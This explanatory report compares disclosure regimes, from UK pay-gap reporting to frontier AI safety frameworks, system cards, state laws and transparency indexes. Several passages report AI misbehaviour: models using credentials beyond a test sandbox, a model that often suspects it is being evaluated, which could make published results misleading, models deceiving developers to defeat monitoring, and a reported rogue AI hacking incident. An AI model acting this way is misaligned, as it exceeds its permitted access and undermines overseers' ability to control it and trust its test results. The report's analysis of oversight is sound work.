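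Employers' published figures have barely changed. The median gap averaged 12% in the first year and has stayed between 12% and 13%, while the gap in average pay fell from about 14% to 13% by 2022/23. This need not contradict the study, because the published figures include much larger firms and everyone on the payroll, and they don't show what would have happened without the rule. According to a CLS Blue Sky Blog post, the gap narrowed between the first and second years only among firms with 250 to 499 employees. That fits the combined study, which looked at firms close to the reporting threshold, but it is a reason not to assume that the 19% applies to a bank with 50,000 staff.

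### Who put pressure on employers

Blundell surveyed about 1,800 British workers in the summer of 2020 to find out whether these workers could have caused the change. He asked them to choose between two jobs, one of which paid more but was at the employer with the highest pay gap in its industry. Among women, 61% chose the employer with the lower gap when the salary difference was 2.5%, and 28% did when it was 15%. On average, women would have given up an estimated 4.9% of their salary to avoid the high-gap employer, while men would have given up nothing.

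An employer that had to pay women 5% more to recruit them would have a strong reason to close its gap. But the question showed people the gap, which a job advertisement does not do. Before drawing attention to the policy, Blundell asked the same workers to rank eight features of a job. The pay gap came last on average, though women ranked it above perks and the employer's environmental impact.

Most workers had not seen their own employer's pay gap, although a single percentage is easy to understand. Among those at covered employers, 11% had looked up their employer's gap and 25% said their employer had told them about it, while 71% had seen a news story about the reports. More than half of the workers surveyed thought their employer had no gap.

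The press was therefore probably the main link between the figures and the public. Newspapers named the "worst offenders" in each industry as the first deadline passed, and interest has risen again at later deadlines. To test whether bad publicity mattered, Blundell and colleagues matched employers to public rankings of 1,342 brands. A company whose pay gap was one standard deviation larger ranked nine or ten places lower. That is less than 1% of the list, so most companies suffered little visible damage to their reputation.

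They also split firms by their advertising spending before the rule. The heavier advertisers closed about a third of their pay gap and the others closed none, as one would expect if companies were protecting their image. But the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically reliable.

Employers may have acted before the public responded to their reports. Blundell's original study found that the gap between men's and women's pay had already narrowed by April 2018, when most of the first reports were just appearing. Managers may also have responded to what they learned by calculating their firm's pay gap. Only a third of firms in a government survey had ever done so before the rule.

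Comparing other countries helps somewhat to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of employers learning their own pay gaps. In Austria, employers had to share pay figures only with their staff, and researchers found no effect on wages. In Canada, university salaries were open to everyone, and the gap between men's and women's pay narrowed. This suggests that publicity matters, but the gap also narrowed in Denmark, where employers reported only to their staff. The reason was again that men's pay grew more slowly.

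### Whether a narrower gap was enough

The pay-gap rule clearly seems to have had an effect near the threshold, but whether it was effective depends on the aim we judge it against. Blundell describes the government's goal as narrowing the gap, and by that standard, closing a fifth of it within a few years is a good result. He notes that years of expanding parental leave and childcare subsidies in Austria had almost no effect on the gap there. If the aim was to make women better off, the rule has not yet achieved it, and Blundell and colleagues conclude that transparency may not be suited to that purpose.

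Slowing the growth of men's pay has some merit, because part of their advantage may have come from harder bargaining instead of better work, and publication gives an employer a reason to refuse their demands. But the employer kept the money that men did not receive instead of passing it to women. In a company with 100 men and 100 women, holding each man's pay 47p lower saves £47 for every hour they all work, while raising each woman's pay by 47p costs £47. Both have nearly the same effect on the published gap, so an employer that cares only about that figure will prefer to hold down men's pay.

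The gap does shrink, so this is not quite gaming, but a percentage gap can shrink without benefiting women. Employers don't have to publish anyone's pay in pounds, so readers can't tell whether a company raised women's pay or held back men's. Adding the median woman's hourly pay to the report would show the difference, though companies might object to revealing their wages to competitors.

Women may gain more over time. The combined study found some evidence, too weak to rely on, that covered firms tried to hire more women into better-paid jobs. Hiring and promotion take years to change a company's senior ranks, and the study's data end in 2021, after the government had suspended the rule during the pandemic.

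### Exit, timing and a figure to compare

British workers cannot leave a job much more easily than American workers can, but the pay-gap rule lets applicants avoid an employer before they join, when it is easiest to say no. American hazard sheets reached people who had already taken the job, and layoff notices reached people who were about to lose it. The British figure also comes out every year, so an employer with a bad one has twelve months to improve it, whereas a plant that has announced its closure does not report again.

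Comparable figures made the press attention to pay gaps possible, because any newspaper can sort 10,000 percentages and print the worst. No reporter could rank factories from hundreds of hazard sheets each, and a layoff notice contains nothing to rank. The three laws differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which difference mattered most. Press attention is not always necessary, though. The employers who switched chemicals did so without any public ranking, because they could buy substitutes, had the hazard sheet before they reordered, and had reason to fear a lawsuit if they ignored it.

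## What frontier AI developers disclose and who can act on it

Frontier AI developers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They publish two main kinds of safety document. A safety framework describes the severe risks a developer tests for and what it will do if a model reaches set thresholds. A system card, released with a model, reports the model's test results and describes its safeguards.

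Developers began publishing both voluntarily, with uneven results. In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), prepared for Governor Gavin Newsom, found "systemic opacity in key areas" and recommended disclosure that outsiders could verify. Three months later, California required the largest developers to publish them. Its legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting," which is close to the definition of targeted transparency, but the law does little to standardize the reporting.

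### The state laws

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. The law's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The strictest duties apply to "large" developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, review it every year and justify any important change within 30 days. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They can include these summaries in a system card.

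The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

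Developers choose their own tests and thresholds, so two developers can comply fully while using different ones. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what they removed and why.

A large developer must follow the framework it wrote, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This turns a company's promises into legal duties, but it probably also discourages precise promises. A framework that commits a developer to "appropriate testing" is much harder to break than one that names a test and a passing score.

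New York's RAISE Act is similar. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended text from the New York State Senate creates an office in the state's financial regulator to run the law, charges the large developers for its costs, and gives private citizens no right to sue.

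Federal action could still undo both laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 11, 2025 executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, and California's law expressly does not apply where federal law overrides it. A discussion draft from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *The Great American AI Act*, also addresses catastrophic risk from AI. In September 2026, Congress was still considering how to regulate AI.

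### Europe and the White House Accord

The European Union's AI Act applies stricter duties to models it considers a systemic risk. It presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office their full framework and a detailed report on each model. They need to publish summaries only as far as this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

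The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to companies that build products on those models. These companies therefore receive information that the public doesn't.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments with no legal force (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX.

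The Accord set no dates, but in December the companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

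Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the aim was to give the American people and customers confidence in the technology, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). But the auditors' reports go to the companies' boards, and the roadmap is the only item on the list of deadlines that a company has to announce.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code | White House Accord |
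|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | In force | In force from January 1, 2027 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Voluntary |
| Who has the strictest duties | Developers above 10^26 calculations and $500 million in revenue | The same | Developers of models above 10^25 calculations | Six signatories |
| What the public gets | Framework and a report on each new model | The same | Summary of training data, some safety summaries | Roadmap for safety controls |
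| What stays private | Risks from internal use, incident reports | The same | Full framework, model reports, incident reports | Auditors' reports |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None announced |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

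The penalties differ far more than the duties. For a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum European penalty would be $1.5 billion. California's $1 million penalty equals about ten minutes of that revenue.

### What the public does not see

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The office must keep the summary confidential. Developers must publish a report on a model only when they make it available to others, so a company that keeps its strongest model for its own researchers does not have to publish one.

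Incident reports are confidential too, and exempt from California's public-records law. From January 2027 the office must produce a yearly report on incidents, with the details anonymized and combined. Customers will be able to learn that incidents happened, but not whose model was involved. The definition of an incident is also narrow. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, counts only if it leads to death or injury.

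Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could help the next person who tries. But customers and investors cannot react to facts they never receive. In Los Angeles, hygiene scores did not affect restaurants' revenue until the county put them in the window. The confidential reports can still influence a regulator, but their effect then depends much more on the regulator's powers than on the public's interest.

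### Consumers

Nobody appears to have measured how many consumers have opened a system card, so any judgment about their use of these documents is largely inference. Many people care about the risks of AI, but that doesn't mean they want a system card. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 31% said they were worried about generative AI, 17% pessimistic, 27% optimistic and 11% excited.

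The documents are poorly suited to helping people choose a chatbot. California requires developers to post them on their websites, but not in the app where someone signs up. They are also long and technical. Anthropic's system card for its Claude 4 models was already about 120 pages long in May 2025. A consumer who read one would find little about everyday concerns such as wrong medical advice, because the required summaries cover catastrophic risks.

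Consumers can choose between several chatbots and can usually leave one easily, so they are more like restaurant diners than water customers. But they have nothing like the hygiene grade card in a restaurant's window to help them choose.

### A business customer and a system card

Among the developers' customers, companies that buy AI services seem the most promising users of the report. They have more money at stake than other customers, and many employ people who can read technical documents. Developers must publish the report no later than they release the model, so it is available when these companies choose a model.

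Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to work through its internal files and is choosing between Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026. One of Anthropic's published safety tests is directly relevant. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, and recorded how often they used login credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security reported in November that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

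The bank learns that Mythos 5.2 does far better on this test than Mythos 5 and about as well as Opus 5.5. It can't treat the 3.1% as the chance of trouble in its own systems, because the figure depends on which scenarios Anthropic wrote and how much Anthropic weakened the sandbox. The bank also can't use these results to compare Anthropic's models with GPT-6.2 Astra, because they cover only Anthropic's models and no disclosure law requires OpenAI to run the same scenarios.

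The companies' overall risk ratings don't help the bank compare the models either, because each company wrote its own thresholds and the two ratings concern different dangers. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biological risk, while OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. An SUV buyer, by contrast, can tell from the star ratings that a three-star model is less likely to roll over than a two-star one.

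Developers could supply one. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their internal safety tests on each other's models and published the results, so the obstacle is not purely technical.

Outside auditors might also help business customers, but the Accord leaves their role vague. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm to examine a few controls, and customers could mistake a favorable report for approval of the whole system. Customers need to know who did the assessment, which safeguards they examined and what they left out. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the Accord does leave these points undefined.

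### Whose risk the buyer considers

Even a perfectly clear card might not lead the bank to choose the safer model, because a catastrophe caused by AI would mostly hurt people who had no part in the purchase. A diner who avoids a dirty restaurant, by contrast, protects their own health, and that choice also pushes the restaurant to clean up, which protects other diners.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose model A has a 1% chance each year of contributing to a disaster that costs $100 billion, and model B has half that chance. The expected damage is $1 billion a year for A and $500 million for B. If A has 10,000 business customers and the risk falls in proportion as they leave, each customer that switches to B saves the public $50,000 a year:

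$500 million ÷ 10,000 = $50,000.

Now suppose that B costs each customer $20,000 a year more than A. Switching is still worthwhile for society. But a bank that would bear one ten-thousandth of the damage gets only $5 of the saving, so it stays with A. The true gap between the bank's benefit and society's may be wider, because a terrorist's chance of getting help from a model hardly depends on which model a bank uses.

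The two kinds of risk sometimes overlap. An agent that uses credentials nobody gave it is a security problem for the bank and an early form of the loss of control that legislators fear, so customers acting in their own interest could push developers to reduce both risks. Customers are least likely to apply this pressure over biological weapons. Most gain nothing directly from safeguards against them, and a drug company may prefer a developer with weaker safeguards if a model refuses to answer its legitimate questions.

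### Investors

Anthropic's stock market listing on November 19, 2026, which the Associated Press described as the largest on record, created a large new group of users for the company's disclosures. Anyone can now buy or sell its shares within seconds, whereas previously only private investors could buy them, and professional analysts study its filings.

American securities law lets people who buy newly issued shares sue over materially false statements in the offering documents, whereas under the California and New York AI laws only the attorney general can seek penalties. Neither AI law counts a fall in the value of shares as property damage when deciding whether a risk is catastrophic, so they were clearly not written for shareholders.

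The filings already include safety information. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. In an amended filing of November 10, the company said it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A campaigner may read this as a warning, while an investor may reasonably read it as a sign that Anthropic will have better products than its rivals. If the second reading dominates, the disclosure could raise the share price and reward Anthropic for developing the kind of AI that the threshold was supposed to make people careful about.

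Investors also have reasons to worry about safety, since an accident could bring lawsuits or lead a government to restrict a model's release. It is too early to tell how much weight they give to safety. By early December, Anthropic had been listed for less than three weeks, and a change in its share price could have many causes. Google and Meta have had public shareholders for years, but those shareholders also own part of an advertising business, which makes their reaction to a system card harder to detect.

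### Employees and applicants

Employees know far more than they could learn from any published report, and they are hard to replace. Jan Leike, who had helped lead a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products, and soon joined Anthropic. Leike's experience inside the company, rather than its disclosures, led to both exit and voice.

California's law does more to strengthen people's ability to raise concerns (voice) than their ability to leave (exit). Its new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public safety, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general or to a manager with authority to investigate. A large developer must also offer them an anonymous internal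 channel for reports, update them monthly on its investigation, and share the reports with its directors and officers each quarter. An engineer who trains models and notices a danger may have to rely on older, more general whistleblower rules.

Applicants to AI companies have to rely on public documents. They can read a developer's framework before accepting an offer, unlike an American hazard sheet, and researchers in the field can understand it. Like the British workers who ranked the pay gap last, applicants may care more about pay or interesting work. There seem to be no comparable figures for AI applicants, though those who specialize in safety are the most likely to read the frameworks.

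### Regulators and outside researchers

Regulators have the strongest reason to use safety information and receive the most of it, but their powers vary. European officials can order a developer to restrict a model or take it off the market. The two American laws let officials punish a developer for a missing or false report or a broken promise, but not block a model because its risks are too high. Those officials can pass information to other authorities that may be able to act.

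According to Newsday, a June 2026 executive order set up a framework, voluntary for developers, that lets federal officials examine the most advanced models for national-security risks for up to a month before release. The administration did not publish the framework, so the public could not see what officials learned about the models or how they judged them. In September a group of organizations asked the administration to publish it in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), arguing that Congress needed it to write rules for frontier AI.

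Outside researchers are the most likely to read a whole system card. They understand the tests, can notice when a developer drops one, and can compare companies over time, as the Foundation Model Transparency Index does for disclosure. They can also test a released model themselves, whereas a patient could not check a surgeon's results. But few are large customers, so they depend on journalists, buyers or officials to use their findings to put pressure on developers, much as campaign groups needed bank regulators. Bommasani and colleagues recommended a "safe harbor" that would legally protect outside evaluators who test in good faith. California's law protects whistleblowers but contains no such safe harbor.

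### A number that everyone could report

In their 2013 *Science* article, Weil, Graham and Fung advised against disclosure where there is no consensus on how to measure the problem. AI companies have begun to argue about a common measure, but the one under discussion tracks how capable a model is rather than how safe it is.

On November 30, 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. As The Next Web reported, the suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next, then:

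Perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gives the first word a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.125 has a perplexity of:

(0.5 × 0.125)^(−1/2) = 4.

On average, it is as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower number.

Perplexity is attractive because it is a single figure that anyone with the right access can calculate. For scores to be comparable, companies would have to use the same text and adjust for differences in how their models split it into pieces. They also could not train on that text beforehand, or the score would partly measure memorization.

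Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected its use to push developers toward reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. That could make a model much better at breaking into computers, for example, without improving its prediction of ordinary text, which is what perplexity measures. A company near a limit could therefore keep making its models more capable without appearing to.

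The objection is convincing, and it marks a contrast with rollover ratings. The main way for carmakers to raise a vehicle's stability factor was to make the vehicle wider or lower, which reduced rollovers. NHTSA had also checked the factor against crash records. No one can check a score for catastrophic AI risk this way, because there is no large record of AI catastrophes. An agreed number could still help developers pace their work, but a customer could not use it to tell which model is less dangerous.

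### When a model suspects a test

System cards rely on models behaving in use roughly as they do in tests, which is becoming harder to take for granted. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. Anthropic had also found that the model voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models did, and acknowledged that this makes its real-world behavior harder to predict.

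Suspecting a test is not the same as behaving better because of it, and the 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 did so. But if a model did, its published results could be badly misleading. Suppose that a model breaks a rule 2% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, the card reports a rate of about 2.3%:

0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 10% = 2.3%.

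If it has the same suspicion in only 10% of real work, the customer experiences a rate of about 9.2%:

0.10 × 2% + 0.90 × 10% = 9.2%.

These rates are invented. The problem resembles a restaurant cleaning when an inspection is due, except that Los Angeles inspectors could arrive unannounced. Testers can try to make their scenarios more realistic, but models may also get better at telling tests from real use as they improve.

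Records from real use would be a valuable check on test results, and the confidentiality rules harm public understanding most by withholding these records. Both state laws require developers to report when a model deceives them to defeat monitoring, outside a test for such deception, and materially increases catastrophic risk. These reports go to the authorities rather than the public, which receives the test results.

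### Grades and the people who award them

A simple grade would make these disclosures easy to understand. The best-known attempt is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D−.

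Anyone can understand these grades, and a newspaper can print them in one line. They also differ between companies, which suggests that customers have a choice. But the panel has to judge how good a company's plans are for risks that have never occurred, whereas a Los Angeles restaurant inspector deducts a fixed number of points for cockroaches. The institute also decides which areas to include and how to combine them.

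The weights can matter a great deal. Take an invented company that earns an A (4 points) for sharing information and a D (1 point) for its plans to control very advanced AI. If the two count equally, it averages 2.5, between a C+ and a B−. If the plans make up 80% of the grade, it scores 1.6, about a C−:

0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6.

A bank may care mostly about current failures and security, while the institute also gives weight to long-term plans. Neither weighting is wrong, but they suit different users. The grades also cover whole companies, whereas a buyer chooses a particular model. The index is useful for spotting companies that do very little, but less so for choosing between one graded C+ and one graded C.

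### Lessons from training-data disclosure

Some governments already require AI developers to disclose the data they train on. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares these rules with research on disclosure elsewhere and identifies three gaps.

The specification gap is the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and what it makes companies disclose. California's training-data law, AB 2013, requires developers to state whether their data include copyrighted material. A novelist who wants to know whether a model was trained on a particular novel would need a way to search the data, and Shen and colleagues found no policy that requires one.

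Disclosure laws require more than anyone checks. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. Enforcement would likely come through the state's unfair-competition law, which carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, while an honest disclosure can expose a developer to a copyright suit that costs much more. Shen and colleagues find the same weakness in nutrition labels, the usual model for AI disclosure. When federal officials sampled foods in 1994, the labels on 48% of products were wrong about vitamin A and C content, and regulators later stopped random sampling.

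The impact gap remains even when disclosures are accurate. Consumers may not understand them, or may have no alternative to switch to, since most developers train on as much of the internet as they can. Companies may also respond in unintended ways. After U.S. law required allergen labeling for sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient because companies risked little by over-reporting. Shen and colleagues recommend standard formats and rules written for journalists, researchers and other intermediaries who can interpret the data.

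The specification argument applies almost unchanged to safety disclosures. A customer who wants to know which of two models is safer needs results from the same tests, but the state laws require only summaries of whatever tests each developer chose. The data rules also affect safety results directly, because a good score means little if the model has trained on the test's questions, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it has.

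Enforcement is somewhat better for safety disclosures. California's safety law names an enforcer, bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects some of the people who would know about them. Researchers can also test a released model, which they cannot do with hidden training data. They still need the developer's help to test a model with its safeguards off or to examine an unreleased model.

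The lack of alternatives is the part of the argument that applies least to AI developers. Developers may all use similar data, but they do not all take the same precautions, and a company that cared about the difference could buy from a more careful developer. It might not, though, because it would be paying mainly to protect other people.

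## Whether frontier AI developers notice and respond

Frontier AI developers should find it easier than most disclosers to notice what people think of them. There are few developers, journalists cover every major release, and safety researchers often publish detailed criticism within days. Developers can also count cancelled subscriptions as they happen. People who leave a chatbot in protest usually explain why online, whereas a carmaker with poor SUV sales has to guess the reason.

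In October 2026, a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices leaked to the press. Safety advocates were angry because they thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised within days to revise the bill. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic's public reply addressed specific complaints but missed the main one. Anthropic noticed the reaction quickly, then, but may have misread it. The reaction followed a leak, so no disclosure law played a part.

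### Why a developer may notice and carry on

A developer can understand a complaint and still lose money by acting on it. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue is about to release a model that did badly on a safety test. Releasing it anyway would lose the developer 1% of its revenue ($500 million) as worried customers leave, while spending two months fixing the problem would lose it 4% ($2 billion) to a faster rival.

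Release now: $50 billion × 0.01 = $500 million lost.

Fix first: $50 billion × 0.04 = $2 billion lost.

These figures are invented, but Anthropic has described a similar problem to investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz reads the company's first stock-market filing as saying that it will lose to its rivals unless AI speeds up its own research, and will not slow down alone. Six weeks earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged the industry to "slow the pace" of improvement. A company that agrees with its critics can still fail to act on their concerns because it expects its competitors to carry on.

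A business that leaves one developer over safety concerns also has only a handful of others to choose from, and the one it picks may be no safer.

AI developers can respond faster than carmakers. They can add a safeguard or postpone a release within weeks, so a slow response is more likely to reflect a developer's priorities than its production schedule.

### Three years of transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index offers a rare chance to see how the same AI companies respond to a published ranking over several years. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company reveals how much energy it used to train its main model. No government requires the index, so researchers can use it to study how companies respond to reputational pressure alone.

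These are the scores of the six companies that appear in all three editions.

| Company | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average of these six | 36 | 54 | 43 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

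Some of the rise in 2024 was a response to the first ranking, but the researchers had also changed how they collected information. In 2023 they used only public information, while in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports and discussed the drafts with them for months. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and that some set up internal procedures for preparing their reports. Some of the new information was easy to give. For example, several companies clarified that they did not use human labor to create training data.

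The overall average then fell by 17 points, but that overstates the decline. Among the six companies above, it fell by 11, and the rest of the drop came from changes in which companies the researchers scored. The 2025 edition was also harder to score well on because it added new indicators and raised the standard for several others, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

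A lack of cooperation from some companies may explain part of the fall in scores, but not all of it. Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher, and in 2025 the researchers had to compile Anthropic's from public sources. But OpenAI and Meta both submitted reports, and their scores fell further than Anthropic's, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Some companies also stopped disclosing information they used to give. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

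Five of the companies in the table (all except AI21 Labs) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. They averaged 38 in 2023, 50 in 2024 and 38 again in 2025, when all five ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. Surgeons also seemed to care about falling behind their peers. The threat of embarrassment does not work on every developer, though, since xAI scored 14 out of 100 and did not submit a report.

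The three highest scorers in 2025 were IBM with 95, Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66, all of which sell mainly to other businesses. This may mean that business customers demand more information than consumers do. But none of the three trains models as capable as the leading developers' models, so they may have fewer commercial secrets to protect.

The index measures what companies reveal, so it cannot show whether they became safer. A company earns the same credit for disclosing high carbon emissions as for disclosing low ones. Wan and colleagues found that companies often published safety test results without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

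### Late and missing system cards

In 2025, before any American law required system cards, three developers released important models without one.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March without a model card. It told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model was generally available. After critical press coverage, it published a short card in April, about two months before general release, so the criticism may have sped up publication. Some outside experts complained that the card contained little about safety. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking a promise it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

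OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said the model would not get a system card because it was not a frontier model. The next month, the company published a web page with some safety test results for its models. xAI released Grok 4 in July without a card, and safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized it. xAI published a card in August.

In each case the critics were mainly journalists, researchers and politicians rather than paying customers. Google and xAI may have been preparing their cards anyway, but the criticism hurt their reputations somewhat, and publishing a card takes little effort. None of the three companies withdrew its model. The critics got more documents, but there is little sign that the companies changed their safeguards.

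### Complaints under California's law

California's law took effect in January 2026, and within weeks a dispute began over whether OpenAI had followed its own safety framework, as the law requires.

In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as having "High" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not applied the protections its framework required at that level against misbehavior by the model itself. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said the protections were meant for models that could also work on their own for long periods, which it did not believe this one could do. It told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law.

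The Midas Project could make this complaint only because OpenAI had published both a framework and a risk rating, so users did act on the disclosures. OpenAI responded by explaining what its words meant. There is no sign that the attorney general brought a case over it. The dispute gives companies another reason to avoid precise promises.

State officials acted much more forcefully after a cybersecurity incident. In August 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of an incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026), and the state sued in November. The office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses OpenAI of misleading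 and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

This case probably should not count as a success for California's disclosure law, SB 53. Pho (2026) reported in September, in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack. The claim that OpenAI misled the public might fall under SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, but older consumer-protection rules also prohibit misleading the public. The incident seems to have prompted the case, rather than anything SB 53 made OpenAI publish.

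Critics may also be judging the law by the wrong aim. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes its main purpose as producing evidence for future policy while letting government bodies check what companies claim. By that standard, the law could succeed even if no customer changed developers. The law has already inspired similar rules in New York and Illinois. Some of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify* have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives incident reports, so they know the system well but are not all disinterested.

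### A speedup of just under two

The best-documented test of whether outside scrutiny changes a developer's conduct concerns how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating. Zinner (2026) explains the company's safety policy threshold for this acceleration in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects two years' worth of normal model improvement in one year, and if a substantial part of the speedup is plausibly due to AI doing research rather than just more staff or computing power.

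Anthropic's public risk report of August 14, 2026 described research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), however, quotes the unpublished version as adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

The public learned of the difference because Anthropic had let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read both versions. METR accepts no payment for such work, though developers give it free use of their models. METR calculated that one set of figures in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but said the company might already have crossed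 its threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

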